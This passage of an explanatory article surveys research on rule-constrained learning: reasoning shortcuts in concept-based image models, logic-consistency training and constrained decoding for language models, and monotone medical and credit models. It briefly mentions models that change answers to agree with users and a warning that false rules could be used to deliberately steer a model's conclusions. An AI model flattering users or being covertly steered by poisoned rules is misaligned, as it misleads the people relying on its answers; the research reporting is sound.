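Some shortcuts rename values consistently. In CLE4EVR, an rsbench task with pictures of two objects, the label depends on whether the objects match in colour, shape and material. If a network swaps "red" and "blue" for both objects, every answer stays correct. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, there are 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 ways to name the values without changing an answer, including the correct one.

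Takemura and colleagues proposed treating shortcuts as symmetries of this kind. If symmetries explained all shortcuts, designers could study a few types of error instead of millions of separate ones. They also tried to use symmetry to recognise rules without shortcuts. If swapping two values turns one valid assignment into another, the rules do not determine the concepts. But finding no such swap does not show that the rules are free of shortcuts, because some rules allow longer cycles in which three or more values change places.

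Their definition uses one set of values for all concepts, which does not suit objects with colours, shapes and materials. Xu forced it onto CLE4EVR by numbering the values of each attribute, and 90.9 percent of the pairs of solutions then appeared unrelated. Which shapes looked interchangeable depended on their order in a settings file. Xu therefore allows a separate renaming for each concept, with these results:

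| Task and label | Combinations with this label | Symmetries | Pairs of combinations that no symmetry connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLE4EVR, objects match | 12 | 24 | 0% |
| Kandinsky figures, exactly one pair of objects matches | 162 | 36 | 82.0% |
| BDD-OIA, "stop" with no turn permitted | 812,250 | 2 | 99.9999% |

Symmetries explain everything in CLE4EVR but almost nothing in the driving task. Kandinsky figures contain three objects, and renaming shapes or colours cannot turn a picture in which the first and second match into one in which the first and third match. Apart from changing nothing, the only symmetry in the driving rules is switching "follow" on or off. These symmetries change the values of each concept separately, so they don't cover the confusion of pedestrians with red lights, which exchanges two concepts.

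Xu also trained networks on rsbench's digit arithmetic, with ten random starting points per task, and looked for shortcuts, where a network got the digits wrong but the answer right. In all 94 cases, the product was 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so a network that reads a 7 as a 3 still gets the right answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the shortcuts involved 7 instead.

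These shortcuts were rare (94 in 40,000 evaluations), and many were probably ordinary misreadings. If the networks had misread each digit independently at their usual rates, there would have been 6.2 cases per starting point instead of the 9.4 observed. The low number agrees with the positive theorem, since sums and products of equal digits are all different. It is weak evidence about driving, where the rules are far more ambiguous.

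### Labels, extra rules and extra tasks

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy and can remove every shortcut. In the worst case, though, someone has to label every combination of concepts, because an unrestricted network can be right on the labelled combinations and wrong on the others. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. A large pretrained model could supply the labels more cheaply, but would add its own mistakes.

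According to a table in the 2026 overview, concept labels prevented all shortcuts in tests on digit addition, Kandinsky figures and CLEVR scenes of simple objects. None of the four remedies that researchers had tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, prevented all shortcuts there.

Adding more rules requires no labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light is never red and green at once. The model can then no longer label a pedestrian as a red light when the pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. This works only if the training data contain such scenes, and an unrestricted network could still label pedestrians as red lights wherever no green light is visible. In the addition task, any extra rule would change the task itself.

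Designers can also train one extractor on several tasks, which requires labels for each task but none for the concepts. How much this helps depends on the tasks. For the two digit pairs above, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, the numbers of readings that fit are:

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

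Contrary to the overview, the sum and the product together don't leave only the correct reading. Three shortcuts remain, because exchanging 4 and 5, exchanging 3 and 2, or making both exchanges changes neither the sum nor the product. Comparing the two digits removes these shortcuts.

If a network has only swapped concepts, a designer can look at a few labelled images after training and correct the names. Renaming cannot help when a network uses one concept for both pedestrians and red lights, because its concepts no longer distinguish them.

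### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes need far fewer labels. The designer supplies one or a few labelled pictures of each concept, and the network assigns each new picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, using a single picture per concept and altered copies of it. They compared an older method without prototypes, one that combines prototypes with semantic loss, and their own method, Soft-PNet, which uses prototypes to choose among answers that satisfy the rules.

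In their first task, networks learned from sums of two even or two odd digits and then had to add an even digit to an odd one. In the second, they judged whether a 4-by-4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits was valid. The third used Kandinsky figures, for which the older method was unsuitable. The table shows the percentage of correct concepts before the slash and of correct final answers after it:

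| Task | No prototypes | Prototypes and semantic loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | 27.3 / 5.1 | 85.4 / 73.8 | 96.4 / 93.0 |
| Sudoku boards | 31.8 / 75.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 89.8 |
| Kandinsky figures | – | 91.5 / 83.8 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

The Sudoku boards show the shortcut most clearly. Without prototypes, the network judged about three quarters of the boards correctly but read only 31.8 percent of the digits correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four digits. Renaming the digits leaves a valid board valid, so the labels contain no information about which digit is which. One labelled picture of each digit was enough to supply that information.

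On the even and odd digits, the wrong concepts also led to wrong final answers, because the test used combinations absent from training. The 85.4 percent for prototypes with semantic loss has a standard deviation of 17.2 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that still learned shortcuts.

The theory behind prototypes assumes that pictures of the same concept form a distinct cluster. Handwritten digits mostly do, but pedestrians may not, because a pedestrian can be a small, half-hidden part of a street scene. Prototypes are among the remedies that did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and Galván-López and colleagues leave that dataset to future work.

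### Models that report doubt about their concepts

If nobody can remove the shortcuts, a model's confidence can at least indicate which concepts they affect. Ordinary models don't provide this, because they tend to learn one of the readings that fit and assign it high confidence. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several concept extractors with a loss that favors different readings, and average their outputs.

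Suppose one extractor reports every pedestrian and red light as "red light", and another reports both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, a sign that the user should not rely on either. The extractors agree about green lights, so confidence in that concept stays high. The method needs no concept labels, and according to the overview, five to ten extractors are enough in practice.

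The ensemble has to average the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. Each extractor gives "stop" a probability of 1, so their average does too. A single network that gave each concept an independent probability of 0.5 would also give some probability to both being absent, which would lower its probability of "stop" to 0.75. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one network that can represent dependencies between concepts, and it matches or improves on the ensemble in tests of how well confidence reflects accuracy.

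Marconato and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, including BDD-OIA, and found that it gave more appropriate confidence in the concepts than other ways of estimating uncertainty. Labels would help most for the doubtful concepts, so an annotator can label pedestrians and red lights before green lights. Agreement between the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

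## Language models trained or decoded under rules

Checking a driving model's concepts takes labelled images, but anyone can check a language model by asking it questions in plain English. The answers sometimes contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

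A language model is a network that reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers can penalise contradictory answers during training, which is a soft constraint. They can also run a program that blocks forbidden tokens while the model writes. This gives a guarantee, but the guarantee usually covers only the form of the text.

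### From a question to a penalty

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tune existing models, continuing their training on a small set of new examples. They ask a model a yes-or-no question, such as "Is an albatross a bird?", and treat the probability that the next token is "yes" (or "true", in some versions of the prompt) as the strength of its belief. This gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, so semantic loss works for statements as it does for image labels.

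A negation rule requires that exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" be true. An implication rule might be "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". For each rule, the training program queries the model about each statement in the rule, calculates the probability that the rule holds, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to an albatross being a bird and 0.4 to it being an animal. The rule that birds are animals fails only if the albatross is a bird and not an animal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if the two beliefs are independent. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, about 0.78. Raising "animal" to 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.20. Lowering "bird" to 0.3 would reduce it just as much, but the model would then wrongly doubt that an albatross is a bird.

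Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding known facts to the rule. If the database records that an albatross is a bird, only the combination "bird and animal" counts as a success. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which gives a loss of 1.02. Lowering "bird" to 0.3 raises the loss to 2.12, while raising "animal" to 0.8 lowers it to 0.33.

### Consistency and factual accuracy

The facts and rules come from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements about things such as albatrosses and daffodils. The training set has 1,072 statements about seven things, the test set has 12,636 about 85, and 2,224 general implications connect the statements. Only about a tenth of the statements are true, so a model that always answers "false" would be right about 90 percent of the time. Calanzone and colleagues therefore measure factual accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the model identifies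 most of the true statements and rarely labels a false one true. To measure consistency, they take the implications whose first part the model labels true and count how often it also labels the second part true.

The first model was Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.81 for facts and 0.83 for consistency. Training with the rules raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.99. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced them to 0.03 and 0.72, because the model learned to label almost everything false. ConCoRD, an earlier method in which a solver corrects the model's answers afterwards, reached 0.91 on both.

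The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not quite equal, because rules give the model extra information. If the database lists an albatross as a bird, the rule that birds are animals supplies the label "animal". When ordinary fine-tuning could use 75 percent of all the training facts, including those that otherwise followed only from rules, it scored 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for training with rules. As on ROAD-R, the rules helped most when labels were scarce.

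The results for Llama 2 show how much depends on the choice of rules. The last column gives the share of statements for which the model answered differently when Calanzone and colleagues asked about the negation:

| Model | Factual accuracy (F1) | Implications | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted to reason first | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
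| Llama 2 70B, unchanged | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 7B, negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 7B, implication rules with facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 7B, all rules together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications was almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". Training on all the rules together largely fixed this, but factual accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.75, and the model still contradicted itself on almost one in five negations and one in four implications.

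The training also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia articles rose from 52.3 to 62.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 116.9.

### What carried over to new facts

Macaw's high scores already cover things that were absent from its training, including most of the 85 things in the test set. Calanzone and colleagues suspect this worked because the training and test facts are similar in meaning.

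They tested transfer more directly with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six broad categories, including "dog" and "boat", and asked it about 432 narrower categories that should inherit those properties. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80. Putting two example questions in the prompt, without any training, raised factual accuracy to 0.47.

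The models trained on BeliefBank were also more consistent than the original model on EntailmentBank, where several scientific statements together imply another. This is weaker evidence because every statement in that test is true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would never break an implication.

Transfer can also spread mistakes. The method assumes that the rules are correct. A rule such as "if it is a bird, it can fly" is true of albatrosses but would also teach a model that penguins fly. Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model on false rules to steer its conclusions.

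### Consistent and false

A set of beliefs can obey every rule of logic and still be wrong about the world:

*An albatross is a fish. Every fish has gills. An albatross has gills.*

The third sentence follows from the first two, so the three pass a consistency check. But logical rules only relate statements to each other. To establish whether the statements are true, someone has to compare at least one of them with observations of real albatrosses, or with a database that somebody else has checked.

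Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults of language models are inconsistencies across related inputs, such as when a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a model that gave everybody the same wrong answer would be perfectly consistent, so they recommend combining any consistency loss with a loss on known correct answers.

The probability that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent can't be lower than the probability that the same candidate wins by at least 5 percent, but language models often break this rule when they answer the two questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to reconcile such answers from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Giving all the related forecasts to a language model that had no special training removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts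 4 percent less accurate, measured by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

Their own method, from November 2026, trains a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise a group of related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. The loss combines forecast error, inconsistency and distance from the original forecasts. On questions published after that model's release, the revised forecasts had 9.3 percent less error and 82 to 90 percent less inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, error fell by only 2.7 percent.

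A projection like the one for household budgets removed all inconsistency but reduced the error by only 2.8 percent. If the forecast probabilities are 0.5 for a win by at least 1 percent and 0.6 for a win by at least 5 percent, the nearest consistent pair is 0.55 and 0.55. The projection averages the two regardless of which forecast had better evidence.

### Rewards from solvers and from the model itself

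Other recent methods use reinforcement learning, with a program that scores the model's answers. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), that program is a logic solver. It works out which conclusions follow from the given facts and rules, and the model is rewarded when its answer matches the solver's. The reward is reliable, but the solver checks answers only during training.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a case complies with a list of rules. Training rewards a verdict on the whole list if it is consistent with the original model's verdicts on the individual rules. Those verdicts may be wrong, so the reward may encourage consistency with mistakes. The researchers first tried fine-tuning on consistent examples, but the models often stayed inconsistent in new scenarios.

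*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to a model's statements about itself. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can change either the behaviour or the rule. Success would make the rule a better predictor of behaviour, which is part of what people want from an explanation. It wouldn't show that the behaviour is desirable or that the rule describes the computation producing it.

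None of these training methods gives a guarantee. Pres and colleagues describe a version in which training may choose only weights that satisfy the consistency rule exactly, but no method here does this for a language model. DeepSaDe enforces its own rules this way in a small network by solving for the last layer. A solver can make a group of answers consistent after the model gives them, but Calanzone and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee consistency when the same statements appear in a later group.

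### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding leaves the weights unchanged. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to text obeying a given grammar, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Developers use it when another program has to read the model's output, often in JSON, a standard text format with named fields.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested a JSON schema, meaning a description of the permitted fields, for school-level word problems in mathematics. It has a field called "reason" for text and a field called "answer" for a whole number that is not negative. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for "Sure" and 0.2 for an opening brace. Only the brace is permitted, so its probability becomes 1. The program then forces the name of the first field and allows almost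 any text inside it. In the answer field, the model might give "about" 0.5, "4" 0.3 and "5" 0.2. Blocking "about" leaves 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5". One possible result is:

`{"reason": "6 times 7 is 48", "answer": 48}`

This output satisfies the schema, but its answer is wrong, because 6 times 7 is 42. The grammar restricts which characters may follow which and has no rules for multiplication. To permit only correct answers, the schema would already have to contain them.

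A schema can still rule out some wrong answers. In a task where the model has to join the last letters of four names, Nguyen and colleagues permitted only answers of exactly four letters. But it can also exclude the right answer. If the right answer is −5, a model limited to non-negative numbers can't give it.

Even a valid format is guaranteed only if the model finishes its output. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that blocking invalid tokens raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, although in theory the method should produce 100 percent. A likely reason is that some outputs reached the length limit before the closing brace.

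### How blocking shifts probabilities

Blocking checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with five-digit strings of 0s and 1s. The grammar permits 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings.

Generating strings freely and keeping only the valid ones would produce each of the 17 with probability 1/17. With blocking, both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, the program allows only zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings has probability 1/32.

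The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, generating without the constraint, would then produce a valid text. That chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The weights are then 1/32 and 1/2, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. The semantic probabilistic layer avoids the problem by comparing complete answers, but a language model has far too many possible continuations to add up.

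Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate this chance from the position in the grammar and the proposed token. On average, their best versions reduced the distortion to about a quarter or a fifth of its original level in KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain blocking. The guarantee still holds because the correction changes only the relative probabilities of permitted tokens.

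### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Several studies have found that language models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens that would break it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. For the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy from the request alone.

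Blocking did sharply reduce accuracy in one case. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9 percent of the mathematics problems in free text, but only 29.5 percent when a program enforced XML, another structured format. The outputs had the right form, but the model often filled the answer field with a remark about how to solve the problem instead of a solution.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses from the format request alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7 percent of hard mathematics problems in free text but 52.5 percent when asked to fill in a detailed JSON template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 89.3 to 88.7 percent. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

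The two studies disagree about Haiku, probably because Fan's problems were harder and the template required much more text, including a summary of the problem and a check of each step. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that ran out of space. Lack of space can't fully explain the losses in other models, since GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough room to finish.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking itself does no harm. Write P for the probability of the correct answer without blocking, and Zₜ for the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. With blocking, the probability becomes

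P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the result is never lower than P. If P is 0.3 and blocking removes half the probability at one step, the correct answer rises to 0.6.

The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the model has finished its reasoning, so it doesn't cover reasoning written inside the required format. It also doesn't rule out the distortion in the five-digit example. If 10110 is the correct string, blocking leaves its probability at 1/32, while an exact correction would raise it to 1/17.

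Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on eleven open models agree with the proof: blocking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. When Qwen3-32B extracted answers to the four-name task from reasoning written by Qwen3.5-9B, blocking raised accuracy from 86.8 to 89.9 percent in plain text. Part of the difference from Lee and colleagues' results may come from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required form, whereas Lee and colleagues try to recover answers from badly formatted text.

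Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the format avoids most of the loss. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3 to 82.0 percent. Lee and colleagues used a second request to convert a finished answer into the required format, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in one response and applies the blocking only to the final answer. All its outputs had a valid format, with 5 to 20 extra tokens. With this method, the guarantee covers only the final answer, and the reasoning before it is unconstrained.

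These results concern formats that contain little information about the task. In programming, a grammar can exclude code that would never run. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that small models gain more than large ones when the constraint suits the intended program. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the loss for those models is unknown.

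### Shortcuts in language models

A language model can also reach a correct answer without the intermediate steps that its developers intended. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a question that asks in which city in the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model should identify the author as Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But it can also pick Bloemfontein because the text mentions it alongside the Orange Free State. In 2019 Jiang and Bansal found that models trained on some datasets of such questions often match keywords in this way.

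Researchers also call this a reasoning shortcut, but it differs from the driving model's confusion of pedestrians with red lights. The driving model had fixed rules and learned the wrong concepts. The language model may have learned correctly who Tolkien is and still never use that information.

A closer parallel appears when people ask a language model to invent concepts for a task and write a program that uses them. Stein and colleagues found in 2025 that the concepts can be poorly connected to the input even when the program's answers are highly accurate. They call such concepts symbol hallucinations. Marconato and colleagues consider them prompted models' counterpart to reasoning shortcuts, although no fixed set of ambiguous rules causes them.

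It is an open question whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The existing theory assumes a network that extracts concepts and a separate layer that applies known rules, but a language model has no such division. If a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, both can be wrong in ways that cancel out, so many more shortcuts are possible. Labels for the concepts then help less, because a model can get every concept right and still learn the wrong rule.

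Pretraining on large amounts of text and images may prevent some shortcuts. Captions work partly like concept labels, and a model that has to match millions of them with pictures probably needs to tell red from round. But Marconato and colleagues urge caution because, in recent tests, models trained on both images and text sometimes failed to recognise basic visual concepts.

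## Medical and credit models that may move in only one direction

Doctors and loan officers often know which way an input should push a prediction, even when they don't know how far. More debt should not make a borrower look safer, and an extra illness should not make a patient look healthier. A monotonicity rule formalizes this expectation by requiring that, if two cases differ only in one input, the case with the higher value never gets a lower output. A rule can also require the reverse, such as that a higher income never raises the predicted risk.

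Debt and age are already numbers, so the rule doesn't depend on a network extracting the right concept from an image. People without technical training can understand the rule, but they can easily read too much into it, because real patients and borrowers rarely differ in only one input.

### Two ways to guarantee the direction

Suppose a network predicts a borrower's risk from the debt d, in tens of thousands of dollars, using two ReLU neurons:

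risk = 2 × max(0, d − 1) + c × max(0, d − 3)

Here c is a weight that training adjusts. The risk is flat up to a debt of 1, rises with a slope of 2 between 1 and 3, and has a slope of 2 + c above 3. Three values of c show the possibilities:

| c | Slope above 3 | Risk at d = 3 and d = 5 | No negative weights on the neurons | Risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
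| −1 | 1 | 4 and 6 | No | Yes |
| −3 | −1 | 4 and 2 | No | No |

The simplest guarantee comes from forbidding negative weights. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) includes a short proof for this type of network. If no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of y, multiplying both by non-negative weights and adding the same constants preserves that order. Applying a function that never decreases, such as a ReLU, also preserves it, so the order holds through every layer. Inputs with no required direction can still have weights of either sign in the first layer. Unlike DeepSaDe's guarantee for household budgets, this one needs no limits on the inputs.

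The restriction also excludes c = −1, although that network obeys the rule. With ReLUs and non-negative weights, the slope can never shrink as the input rises, so the network cannot represent the many real risks that rise and then level off. Older monotone networks could represent such risks with neurons whose output flattens at both ends, but these neurons are hard to train because their gradients nearly vanish there.

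Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that ReLUs are enough if they alternate with their mirror image, min(0, x). For example,

max(0, 1 + min(0, d − 1))

rises from 0 to 1 as d does and then stays at 1, without any negative weight on a neuron. Four layers of this kind can approximate any function that never decreases. In the network they recommend, the sign of each weight determines which of the two versions applies, so training can use weights of either sign and the output still never falls.

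The other approach is to train the network without restricting its weights and then prove that the slope is never negative. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) does this with mixed-integer linear programming, which handles both ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables. Each ReLU has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. For c = −1, the lowest slope is 0, so the proof succeeds. Interval bounds on the slope would be too wide to prove this, because they would allow a slope of −1. For c = −3, the solver finds a counterexample. Sartor and colleagues note that such proofs can require too much computation to be practical.

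COMET, the system in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), retrains a network on the counterexamples that a solver finds. This improved the network's accuracy but did not guarantee that it would follow the rule. A further step, called a monotonic envelope, provides the guarantee. In one version, a solver finds the highest output at any lower debt, and the system returns that output if it exceeds the network's own. With c = −3, the network gives a risk of 2 for a debt of 5 but 4 for a debt of 3, so the envelope raises the answer for a debt of 5 to 4.

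### Accuracy of recent monotone networks

Sartor and colleagues compared their network with eight other methods that guarantee monotonicity. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tested a different design, which learns a curve for each connection between neurons, on some of the same data. The table also includes a basic network with non-negative weights. The first dataset, COMPAS, concerns whether defendants reoffend. Accuracy is in percent:

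| Prediction | Inputs with a rule | Basic network | Sartor and colleagues | Kolmogorov-Arnold network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 4 of 13 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Loan default | 5 of 28 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Heart disease | 2 of 13 | 89 | 94 | 89.6 |

On reoffending and loans, the choice of method hardly matters. The lead on heart disease is larger, but the newer design did not come close to it. On chest X-rays, the newer design reached 68.7 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the best rival. Sartor and colleagues included only models with a guarantee, so their figures don't show how much the rule itself raises or lowers accuracy.

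### How a model learned that asthma protects patients

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. The models predicted each patient's risk of death so doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program, which learned readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers this risk.

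Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted low risk would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. Instead, they chose logistic regression, a simple model with one visible weight for each input.

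Caruana and colleagues later returned to records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.86 percent of whom had died. Their new model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, together with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Doctors can look at each curve and change it without retraining the rest. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for logistic regression. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Its curves showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

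### What a rule about asthma would repair

Suppose an average patient has a score of −2.2, which means a 10 percent risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.4. A patient with asthma who is otherwise average then has a score of −2.6 and a predicted risk of 6.9 percent. Under the rule "asthma may not lower risk", asthma's contribution can't be negative. A negative value would still fit the data better, so training would probably set the contribution to zero, and the predicted risk would rise to 10 percent.

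This removes the false reassurance, but a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs to know the risk without hospital care. Caruana and colleagues say that this risk is much higher for people with asthma. If the true risk were 30 percent, a prediction of 10 percent would satisfy the rule and still be badly wrong. The records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to provide the right figure. An expert can redraw the asthma term above zero, but has to get the size of the increase from another source.

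The rule also corrects only the input it names. A designer who had heard only about asthma would have left the model's handling of chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list of conditions that seemed to lower risk. The rule would also make predictions worse for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under the care that patients usually receive. Caruana points out in the same talk that the original model is correct for that purpose.

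Risk does not always move in the one direction people expect. Both very low and very high heart rates raise the risk of death. In a second dataset, on hospital readmission within 30 days, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and under regular care.

The way data are coded can also undermine a rule. In the pneumonia records, 91 percent of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means the rate was normal or nobody measured it. A rule that risk may not fall as heart rate rises would treat all these patients as having the lowest heart rate.

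### How a correlated input can hide the effect

The InterpretML software package trains models that add up curves in this way. Users can impose monotonicity during training, but the package's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page generally recommends against it. Training may compensate for the restriction on one input by using a correlated input, which can hide the violation.

Suppose the pneumonia records also show whether a patient has an inhaler, and nearly everyone with asthma has one. The same data can then lead to several models:

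| Model | Asthma | Inhaler | Total for a patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Rule on asthma during training | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Another model that obeys the rule | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Rule on both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models all predict a risk of 6.9 percent for a patient with asthma and an inhaler. The second and third obey the rule about asthma, since changing that input alone never lowers the risk. A doctor who looked only at the asthma term would think the designers had solved the problem, and in the third model asthma even appears to raise the risk. A proof of monotonicity would be correct for the second and third models, but it would compare a patient who has asthma and an inhaler with one who has only the inhaler, and almost no such pairs exist in the hospital.

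In *Monotone models*, an online discussion that a user called Garve started, Caruana describes the extreme case of two identical copies of one input. If the rule covers only one copy, the model learns to undo the rule's effect through the other. Caruana says this can happen with every learning method, although the curves at least make it easier to see.

InterpretML therefore recommends training without the rule and correcting the curve afterwards with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that moves in only one direction. If a curve has the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for four equally large age groups, the correction replaces the middle two with their average, 0.25. Because the model is not retrained, no other input can take over the effect that the correction removes.

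However, the model may already have spread the effect over several inputs. Garve trained a model on 10,000 artificial examples that contained two copies of one input, and the model divided the importance about equally between them. If training had given −0.2 to asthma and −0.2 to the inhaler, setting only the asthma term to zero would leave half the error. The correction also leaves the terms for pairs of inputs unchanged, so InterpretML advises removing any pair that includes the restricted input.

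Garve objected that correcting a model after training alters what it has learned, and preferred to apply a rule during training. Caruana agreed that this is the best approach when every input needs a rule, because then no unrestricted input is left to absorb the effect. InterpretML also makes an exception for physical systems in which the direction is certain. In practice, a hospital or bank should compare predictions for real groups, such as all patients with asthma, as well as check each input separately.

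### Whether experts prefer the expected direction

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) tested whether monotonicity makes doctors more willing to use a model. Their program used patients' ages, education and answers to memory questions to learn short lists of tests for early signs of dementia. Without a monotonicity rule, some lists used wrong answers as evidence of health. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

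The researchers drew 16 random samples of 200 patients and learned one list with monotonicity rules and one without from each. They printed the 32 lists on separate sheets and gave them in random order to two neurologists, who rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. The average ratings were:

| Rater | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who worked on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
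| Neurologist from outside the project | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both increases are statistically significant, and the lists in the two groups were of similar length. But there were only two raters, and the first knew that the project aimed to produce understandable lists. The second rater was still unwilling to use most of the lists, even when they followed the expected directions.

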